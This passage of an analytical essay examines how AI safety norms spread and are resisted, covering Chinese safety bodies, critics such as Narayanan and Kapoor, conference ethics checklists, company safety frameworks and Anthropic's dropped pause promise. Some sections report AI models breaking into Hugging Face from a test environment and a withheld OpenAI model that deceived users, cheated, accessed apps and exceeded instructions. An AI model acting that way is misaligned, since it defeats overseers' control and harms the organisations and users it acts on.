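The other large gap in the list is Chinese laboratories. Their employees had little reason to sign a request to the American government, so their absence does not show that they disagree. The growth of safety institutions in China is better evidence. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) trace that growth in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and party documents.

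They found that the concern began with a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. In 2023 prominent Chinese figures signed the extinction statement and attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, which helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China. So the extinction statement may have had more influence there than its one-sentence length suggests. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and signed a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. A similar worry was behind the American letter two years later.

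In February 2025 some of the leading Chinese advocates launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. They included Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, they are norm entrepreneurs who have built a platform. The association links existing institutions, with Tsinghua University at the centre, so the government did not have to choose among them.

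The association's main job is to represent China in discussions abroad. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues reported that it did not test AI models itself, unlike the British and American institutes, although several of its members ran their own tests. They think the government supported the association largely because it wanted to take part in global discussions, and that the government's immediate priority was to use AI for economic growth. The association is therefore good evidence that concern about catastrophic risk has spread among influential Chinese scientists, but weak evidence that China would accept a slowdown.

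It also brings together universities, government-backed research centres and groups under the industry ministry, rather than the companies that build most of China's leading models. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, but these covered measures such as testing models, not slowing down. The scientists can probably best influence the companies through the state, because academics in China often advise senior officials. Singer and colleagues cite a speech by President Xi Jinping as a sign that the group may already be influencing the leadership's thinking.

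## Who resists AI safety norms, and on what grounds?

Open letters show who supports restraint in AI, but people who like things as they are have little reason to sign one. Opponents of safety norms have mostly made their case in essays, speeches and research papers. Most of them object to particular norms rather than to safety itself, and their reasons often conflict.

### Openness, the older norm

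A researcher who refuses to withhold a finding is also following a norm, the open sharing of results, which the sociologist Robert Merton listed among the ideals of science in 1942. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* describes how AI researchers have built this norm into their routines through public benchmarks, reproducibility checklists and the release of code and data.

Many apply the same standard to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, signed a statement organised by Mozilla. The signatories accepted that open models carry risks, but argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer and that tight control by a few companies is dangerous in itself. Open weights also let outsiders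 study how models fail.

The usual reply is that nobody can recall weights after releasing them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, makes this case. It points out that users can remove a model's safeguards, and suggests that companies could give selected researchers access instead. But companies would then be choosing who inspects their models.

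*Epistemic Norms* proposes a compromise with four levels of disclosure and a procedure for deciding what is too hazardous to publish. In its pilot study, none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. The sample is tiny, but it shows why secrecy worries people. If outsiders rarely check such work now, publishing less would make checking even harder.

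### Does delay cost lives?

Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". If slowing AI delays a cure by two years, the people the disease kills in those two years die because of the delay. They are easy to leave out of the argument because nobody can name them in advance, and the same is true of the victims of a future catastrophe.

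Whether delaying advanced AI would save lives depends on how much the delay would reduce extinction risk. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. On the generous assumption that advanced AI would end all deaths the day it arrived, a one-year delay would lead to about 60 million deaths, or 0.75% of everyone alive. The delay would still save lives overall if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. For someone who puts that chance at 5%, a year of safety work would have to remove about a seventh of the risk. Accelerationists doubt that the risk is so large or that waiting would reduce it. Their argument against delay applies much less strongly to a norm of testing before release, which might delay a model by weeks.

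A few people in the industry hold the more radical view that superintelligent AIs deserve a future more than humans do. The journalist Jasmine Sun told Qureshi about one of them. Sun does not think this belief is common in AI laboratories, but says it makes safety policy harder to advance. Evidence about risks to humans would not persuade someone who held it.

### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI may matter as much as electricity but needs no drastic intervention. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI's effects will take decades, because organisations change slowly and are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. They expect people to notice a system's bad behaviour in minor tasks long before anyone trusts it with important ones.

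Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle the question. They compare it to the risk from an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the matter. They also reject basing AI policy on estimates of the probability of catastrophe, because there are no similar past events from which to calculate it. They argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

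Narayanan and Kapoor particularly oppose limits on who may build powerful models, such as licences or bans on open weights. They argue that enforcement would have to become increasingly harsh because the knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling. Restrictions would also leave fewer suppliers, so a flaw in one model could expose every product built on it. They prefer to strengthen defences where attacks occur. For example, a request for a persuasive email may not show whether it is for marketing or fraud, but email filters can check for suspicious patterns.

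*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns against waiting for evidence of disasters that have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, disputes six claims made in *AI as Normal Technology*, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without aligning it.

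The break-in at Hugging Face also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks will come mainly from deployment, because OpenAI's models got out of a test environment. They could answer that better security at Hugging Face, the kind of defence they recommend, might have stopped the attack.

Narayanan (2026) later said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to a leading AI conference, that the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously without "losing sleep over it". The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* that month thought automated AI research might be close.

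### Rivals and incumbents

Another objection is that a company or country that holds back only helps its rivals. Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. AI companies similarly argue that responsible developers must build powerful AI before irresponsible ones do. This objection is hard to answer when only one company or country would be slowing down.

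This argument is weaker against slowing down together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report on points of agreement among international researchers, holds that racing may be against everyone's interests if it means cutting corners. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a country with lax safety rules mostly harms itself when accidents happen. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. The comparison works for accidents with local effects, but a model that can break into computers abroad also endangers other countries.

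Some critics suspect that safety rules protect large companies from competition. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen compared supporters of AI regulation to the "Baptists and bootleggers" of Prohibition, meaning the sincere reformers and the smugglers who profited from the ban. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that when a big incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask who benefits.

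The evidence that AI safety rules protect large companies from competition is mixed. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most start-ups would have been exempt. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, which would be surprising if it protected them. The suspicion is more plausible for bans on open weights, because free models compete directly with the ones that large companies sell.

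### Present harm and future catastrophe

Many scholars of AI ethics, who study harms such as biased hiring software and wrongful denials of benefits, object that concern about future catastrophes draws talent, money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the "distraction argument". At the 2023 AI summit in Britain, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it is not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, interprets the remark as a challenge about whose safety counts.

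The best figures for the objection come from *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), an analysis of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Safety research rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics research. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned direct harm to society, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and just 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. But some of the gap in mentions of harm follows from the definitions used by the language models that sorted the papers, under which ethics research was about harm to people and groups and safety research was about highly capable systems. The growth of safety research also doesn't show that it drew work away from ethics, since both could have grown at the expense of other topics.

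Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has replied that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". This assumes that extinction is likely enough to come first, which the critics dispute. Experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi provide a better reply. They tested the distraction argument on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, and reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) that reading about existential risk did not make people less worried about present harms. They measured public concern, though, and the critics also worry about funding. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said that "the safety groups have money and presence".

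Researchers in the two fields rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. The fields may be less divided than they appear, because about half the researchers with at least two papers had used vocabulary from both.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for problems that AI ethics and AI safety share. They collected 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. They mapped the papers' vocabulary with software, and then one of them labelled each paper's risks and remedies from its title and abstract.

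| | Mostly AI ethics | Both fields | Mostly AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Unfair treatment, management by algorithm, no way to appeal a decision | Opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use | Tampering with reward signals, self-improving systems |
| Remedies | Involving the people affected, correcting bias | Explaining models, learning human values, audits and risk assessments | Monitoring a model's written reasoning |

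Ethics and safety researchers often want the same thing for different reasons. Ethics researchers want explanations so that people can hold someone accountable when a system fails, while safety researchers want them to help prevent the failure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that safety papers are becoming more like ethics papers, though they warn that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound similar.

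Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend working on shared problems instead of attacking, ignoring or merely tolerating the other side. This approach would suit a norm of reporting test results, since both fields distrust current benchmarks. It would help less with a norm of slowing down, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately set aside conflicts over values and money.

### A close-knit community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the AI safety community as ethnographers study a culture, asking how its members come to share beliefs and what they count as knowledge. In research presented at Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), they analysed the community's web forums and career advice, its forecasting, its safety research, and its prize competitions.

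Ahmed and colleagues found that building the AI safety community and producing its knowledge reinforced each other. A student might find the community's forums, take career advice from its members, join an AI company and then use the forums' research at work. Members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas reach governments directly. The researchers worry that the community is insular, with its own sources, vocabulary and sense of what counts as a catastrophe, and they argue that outsiders need to understand this culture to judge its claims.

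Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives more recent examples. Researchers, funders and laboratory staff often live and socialise together in a few cities. Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder that also supports Transformer, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. Many researchers skip peer review because it takes months, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere.

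Frazier (2024) replies in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that the community draws on many countries and disciplines and includes AI developers, who would lose the most from strict rules. But Frazier counts anyone who shares the community's concerns as a member, a much wider group than Ahmed and colleagues studied. Close ties can help a minority keep to a new norm, as the clustering experiments suggest, but they also make it easier for the group to miss its own mistakes.

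### When the wrong norm spreads

A cascade is no evidence that a norm is right. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in 1992 that sensible people can all make the same mistake by copying one another. Suppose researchers decide one at a time whether to adopt a safety test. Each forms a private opinion that is right 70% of the time, and sees what earlier researchers chose but not why. If the first two adopt the test, the third will adopt it even with a private opinion against it, because two opinions outweigh one. Everyone after that does the same, even if the first two were wrong.

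The first two researchers are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they disagree, their choices cancel out and the next two start again. The group therefore settles on the wrong choice in 9 of every 58 cases, or about 16% of the time. A secret ballot of 100 such researchers would almost never make the wrong choice. So a thousand adopters may reflect the judgement of only two people, even without any pressure to conform.

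Eugenics had many of the advantages that help a norm spread. Leading biologists and doctors promoted it, and universities taught it. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907. More than thirty American states eventually had such laws, and doctors sterilised over 60,000 people under them.

AI safety researchers could also be wrong as a group. Transformer cites researchers who compare studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, to work on ape language fifty years ago. They fear that a close-knit group that expects to find scheming will read too much into ambiguous behaviour. That concern is a good reason for outside checks, though it doesn't account for a break-in at another company. A norm could be mistaken even if the danger is real. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a cascade towards closed models would weaken defenders while determined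 attackers trained their own models.

Pressure to conform makes such errors harder to correct because it silences the people who notice them. *Abstracted Away* (2026) describes how its authors felt so alienated in technical AI research that they looked elsewhere for colleagues, whom they found partly through a school of education. People who warn about AI face pressure too. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides.

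### Who could block a norm?

People who resist these norms differ in how much power they have and how far they could compromise. Narayanan and Kapoor have published a list of policies they would accept, but the other entries in the third column below are inferences from each group's arguments.

| Resisters | What they oppose most | What they might accept | Power to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of open models | Withholding weights | Testing before release | High, since one release is enough |
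| Accelerationists | Slowing development | Quick tests and published results | Depends on investors and officials |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Limits on who may build AI | Transparency, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Low, except through argument |
| AI ethics scholars | Safety norms that leave out present harms | Tests that also cover discrimination | Low, except through argument |
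| Companies and governments that fear rivals | Slowing down alone | Slowing down together, with checks | High |

The critics with the least power are potential allies for the less demanding norms. Narayanan and Kapoor hope the policies they list can win agreement from people with very different views of AI. Ethics scholars would probably want a broader norm. Silva notes that most frontier companies' safety frameworks have no trigger for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover it. Adding tests for discrimination could win support, but a norm that covers every harm may lose the clarity that helps norms spread.

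Even a few developers of open models can defeat a norm of withholding them. As with fission research in 1939, one capable group that publishes makes everyone else's silence nearly useless. A norm of testing before release would hold up better if some developers refused to follow it, because each test is useful even if others don't test.

Companies and governments that fear their rivals have the most power over a slowdown. Some of them say they would slow down if others did, so a conditional commitment might satisfy them. But a government that believes the winner takes everything has a strong reason to sign such an agreement and then cheat, so its rivals would need a way to check its compliance.

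## Have safety norms changed what AI researchers and laboratories do?

AI conferences and companies have written several safety norms into their rules despite opposition. The oldest of these rules date from 2019 and 2020, long enough ago to check what the adopters did afterward. In general, they changed what they disclosed much more than what they built, although OpenAI and Anthropic both held some work back in 2026.

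### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began to require every paper to include a statement about the work's broader impact on society, good and bad. The organisers gave authors little guidance, as *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes, and did not reject papers because of the statement alone.

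*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) examined all 1,898 accepted papers and found that only 10% had in effect opted out of writing a statement, for example by writing "not applicable". The rate was 25% among theory papers and 2% among applications papers. But the average statement was only 169 words long, and authors wrote more about benefits than harms. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a model the company was already selling access to.

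The conference also set up an ethics review, which had more force. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), 13 papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise their impact statements or remove problematic data. The review did affect research, but only very few of the more than 9,000 papers submitted.

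New organisers dropped the separate statement in 2021. They said that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility, and introduced a checklist instead.

### What conferences require in 2026

Reproducibility checklists spread quickly. NeurIPS introduced one in 2019, and four other major conferences had a checklist or guideline by 2023, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). Rules on ethics and social impact vary more.

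| Conference | What it asks of authors | How it enforces this |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | A checklist with questions on ethics and on good and bad impacts | Rejects papers without the checklist, but seldom for answering "no" |
| ICML | An impact statement | Accepts a stock sentence from authors with nothing to highlight |
| ICLR | Optional statements on ethics and reproducibility | Reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns |
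| EMNLP and related language conferences | Answers to 23 questions on responsible research | EMNLP published the answers in 2025 |

Some papers reprint the NeurIPS rules, such as *FormCoach* (2025), on exercise coaching, and *ARA* (2026), on automated checks of research. Answering "N/A" to the question about the conference's code of ethics means that the authors have not read the code. That answer is not generally a reason for rejection, so authors could admit they haven't read the code and still have their paper accepted.

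Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, studied the 3,214 checklists from EMNLP 2025. They report that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. When main-track authors answered "no" to a question, 45% of their explanations were empty or at most ten words long. A short explanation can be good, so this figure probably exaggerates the problem. But in 281 of the 1,809 main-track checklists, authors also contradicted themselves, for example by saying they had created no data or software and then saying they had documented it.

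Authors followed the items on reproducibility more often than those on ethics and social impact. This fits the hypothesis that norms spread more easily when they match existing ones, because researchers already believed in reporting their methods. Reporting an experiment's settings is also easier than working out who might misuse the result.

Ethics flags at ICLR are a better test of conduct. They rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, though submissions also grew about fivefold. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 446 flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, and that later appeared publicly in a new version. The authors changed nothing related to the concern in 217 of these papers and changed mainly the wording in 153. They changed their methods or procedures in only 76 (17%), for example by removing personal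 details from data or adding safety tests.

Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still change their scores, and dropped them once the paper was rejected. In the earlier payoff calculation, the penalty *f* disappeared when authors resubmitted to another conference, where nobody knew about the flag. Nishi and colleagues therefore recommend that authors disclose past flags when they resubmit. The study's figures may understate the effect of flags because they exclude projects that authors abandoned, which could not be counted. Some flags may have been mistaken, in which case the authors were right to change nothing.

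*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) argues that long checklists teach researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy. If so, nearly all researchers could comply with a conference's ethics rule while the norm behind it weakened.

What researchers choose to study has changed more. In Silva's count, described earlier, safety papers rose from 0.5% of papers at ten AI conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, using a different definition, put the share at about 2% of all AI research from 2017 to 2022. But researchers can write about safety without following safety norms. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports a small pilot study in which nine of ten alignment papers discussed the limits of their findings, but only one met the standard for transparency.

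### GPT-2 and staged release

The best-known attempt to establish a norm of withholding models began in February 2019. OpenAI had built GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent paragraphs, and feared that people would use it for spam and fake news, so it published only a small version at first. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI hoped other laboratories would adopt this "staged release".

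The delay gained little time. In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Many researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and abandoning openness.

Staged release did not become standard practice. In 2020 OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 private and sold access to the model. This let it cut off people who misused the model, but it also protected the company's revenue, so it is hard to tell how much the decision was motivated by caution. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Someone leaked them within about a week, and Meta released the next version openly that July.

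OpenAI did not publish language-model weights again until August 2025, and it delayed that release by several weeks for extra safety tests. Companies that release weights all at once have seldom had to justify it, so in the terms used earlier, staged release is admirable conduct but not a norm.

### Twelve safety frameworks

The norm of publishing safety frameworks has done better. In a frontier safety framework, a company names the dangerous abilities a model might have, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It also lists the safeguards it will need before a model crosses each threshold and says what it will do if they are not ready.

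Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Four more companies signed later.

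In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund counted 11 companies that had adopted frameworks after Anthropic, making 12 in total, or 60% of the 20 Seoul signatories. About half of the 12 published their frameworks in early February 2025, just before the deadline. The deadline explains this timing at least as well as a cascade of imitation does. None of the companies usually counted is Chinese, although three Chinese companies signed the commitments.

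A count of frameworks also doesn't show what the companies promised, and those promises have changed from version to version. The table compares some promises by Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Promise | Earlier version | By mid-2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: stop if safeguards fall behind | Pause training | Delay only in certain competitive situations | Weaker |
| Anthropic: protect models from the most capable state hackers | Required at a future threshold | Recommended for the whole industry | Weaker |
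| Anthropic: keep existing protections against weapons misuse | Could relax them if rivals had none | Keeps them whatever rivals do | Firmer |
| Anthropic: explain why it is going ahead | No regular report on overall risk | A report every three to six months, covering some internal models | Firmer |
| Anthropic: submit to outside review | No public review of its risk assessments | Required in narrow cases, and a company trust can request more | Firmer |
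| OpenAI: keep requirements whatever rivals do | No exception for rivals' conduct | May adjust them if a rival releases a risky model | Weaker |
| OpenAI: guard against mass persuasion | One of the main risks in the framework | No longer a critical risk | Weaker |

OpenAI made both of its changes in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported the change on persuasion. The exception for rivals applies if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Fortune reported that it drew criticism at the time. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had said that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them too.

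Companies have mostly made their promises to disclose risks firmer, but they have weakened their promises to pause. We would expect this if companies consider what they would give up by following a norm, because a risk report takes staff time while a pause could lose them the market.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Anthropic wrote in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer). Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise.

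Anthropic mainly argued, as critics of acting alone long have, that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Firstpost reported that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

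A second reason was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to deny that a model was dangerous, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would require the company to add costly safeguards or pause. Anthropic's history of the policy (2026) shows that this concern was no longer remote. On 10 February the company judged that its latest model had not yet crossed the threshold of being able to do the work of a junior AI researcher, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced that threshold with a higher one.

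Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has, or will soon have, a model that can greatly speed up AI research and no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, but only while its lead lasts. If every competitor at that level can already make such an argument, Anthropic will wait until it matches them.

This commitment is conditional. Anthropic has promised no delay if even one close competitor is careless, which is the situation it says it expects. Anthropic also judges for itself what its competitors are doing, so they cannot be sure what would make it stop.

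Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends going ahead would have less effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise but not the new reports, and that Anthropic will still mostly evaluate itself.

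But Williams and Freund came to see the new policy more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The old promise was also less firm than many people believed. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, but the 2024 version let it do so whenever a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

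These are good reasons to doubt that the old promise would have held. Dropping it may still have done harm, because employees and critics could have quoted it to argue for a delay. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise at Seoul, which made no exception for careless rivals.

Anthropic announced no pause in training while the promise was in force, but it has delayed work since. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and in November it said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. A policy's wording can therefore overstate or understate what a company does in practice.

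### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI also paused parts of its work on a new model, Astra, in August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier laboratory had publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability. OpenAI called its original safety framework obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. Later that month, it had still not said when its largest training run of one kind would resume, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

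The pause on Astra was short, and OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September. It planned to release a stronger version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the stronger model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked without checking with them.

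OpenAI tested a new model, disliked the result and cancelled the launch, even though the model had been expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). This is the strongest evidence so far that a company has adopted the demanding part of the norm of testing before release, which is withholding a model that tests badly.

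The sacrifice was limited, though. OpenAI had launched three other models that month, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers would also have had good reason to avoid a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions. A harder test would be a model that customers want but that mainly endangers other people.

By November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released, according to more than two dozen sources who spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profits first. The sources were anonymous and Mills gives no figure for how many employees agree, so the report shows serious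 disagreement but not how widely employees support restraint.

A company could satisfy a norm about release by keeping a model internal, but the danger would remain. Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company can also keep using the model for its own research, as when an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If a company can use its best models to build better ones, withholding them from the public may not slow it down at all.

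### What keeping a norm has cost

Employees have sometimes resigned to oppose a project, with mixed results. The 2018 petition against Project Maven eventually drew about 4,000 signatures, and about a dozen Google employees resigned. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out building weapons. The contract was then worth only about $15 million, though it could have grown to $250 million a year, according to an internal email.

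After the protesters' victory, Palantir and other companies took over the project, and in February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles. Google had also become less tolerant of protest, dismissing about 50 employees in April 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The cost *c* of protesting in the earlier payoff calculation had therefore risen sharply.

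Resignations over safety have had even less visible effect on the pace of work. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, left in May 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. People who resign on principle give up much less if a rival will hire them, so a company that treats safety badly should in theory lose talent. But judging by the staff figures given earlier, OpenAI grew more than tenfold between late 2023 and 2026. Resignations may also remove the people who would have argued hardest for caution.

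Departing employees changed the rules on speaking out. After Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, the company stopped enforcing such promises. Anthropic now commits not to use such promises to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. This norm is easy for companies to follow, but it protects the people who might expose violations of norms that are harder to follow.

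The US government imposed the heaviest penalty for keeping a safety norm. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that could cut it off from both the military and its contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

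Anthropic challenged the label in court. In August a federal court in California found that one version of the label was unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court upheld another version by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that the appeals ruling still stood.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in the same week that it dropped its promise to pause. Competition may explain why it held firm on one and not the other. Anthropic could keep its own models out of surveillance whatever other companies did, and it thought this worth doing even if the Pentagon turned to another supplier. But it believed a pause would achieve little, or even do harm, unless its competitors paused too.

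### Drift or learning?

A company can also abandon a norm so gradually that nobody decides to do it. In a study of the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the seals of the shuttle's rockets on earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable, until people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was dangerous.

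Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are exposed to the same process. They compare Challenger with the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, and find four common causes:

- pressure to produce makes safety work look like an obstacle
- past success passes for proof of safety
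- warnings get lost between departments
- outside inspectors come to depend on the people they inspect

Barkett and colleagues see all four in AI companies, which race to release models, treat uneventful releases as reassurance, separate their safety teams from the people who decide on products, and write and enforce their own safety frameworks.

They admit that this does not prove the process is under way. Evidence such as resignations and repeated changes to safety frameworks would also fit companies that are learning. All three of their cases ended in disaster, so these cannot show how often organisations with the same problems avoid it. Research on successful norms has the opposite bias, because it leaves out norms that failed to spread.

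Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether companies are learning or drifting. Changes to their frameworks should follow new information about safety if they are learning, and moves by competitors if they are drifting. With drift, the exceptions for competition should also become more firmly established.

The revisions described above give some support to each explanation. It looks like drift that Anthropic's exception for competitors was limited to an extreme emergency in 2023 but was a general principle in 2026, and that OpenAI added a similar exception in 2025. But learning seems to better explain why OpenAI tightened its controls after its models attacked other organisations, and why Anthropic began to report on the risks of models that it uses only internally.

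Smaller revisions are harder to classify. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of safety tests three days past its three-month deadline, and it then extended the interval to six months. It said the old deadline had led to rushed, poorer tests, which may well be true. In May 2025 it narrowed the range of insiders that its next level of security had to protect against, and eight days later it announced that it had reached that level. Anthropic disclosed both changes, but disclosure is not a complete defence, since NASA's engineers had also documented the damage to the seals.

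Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause fits Vaughan's theory less well, because the theory describes people who stop noticing that they are breaking a rule. Anthropic saw the conflict, deliberately rewrote the rule and published its reasons, though critics may think it chose badly.

### Norms, laws and customers

Norms were not the only pressure on these companies, and some of the changes might have happened without them.

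| Change | Evidence that a norm contributed | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|
| Conference checklists | Researchers proposed and wrote the rules | Authors need publications |
| First three safety frameworks, 2023–24 | No law required them | Governments were already asking companies for safety promises |
| Later frameworks | Several resemble Anthropic's | The Seoul deadline, then laws |
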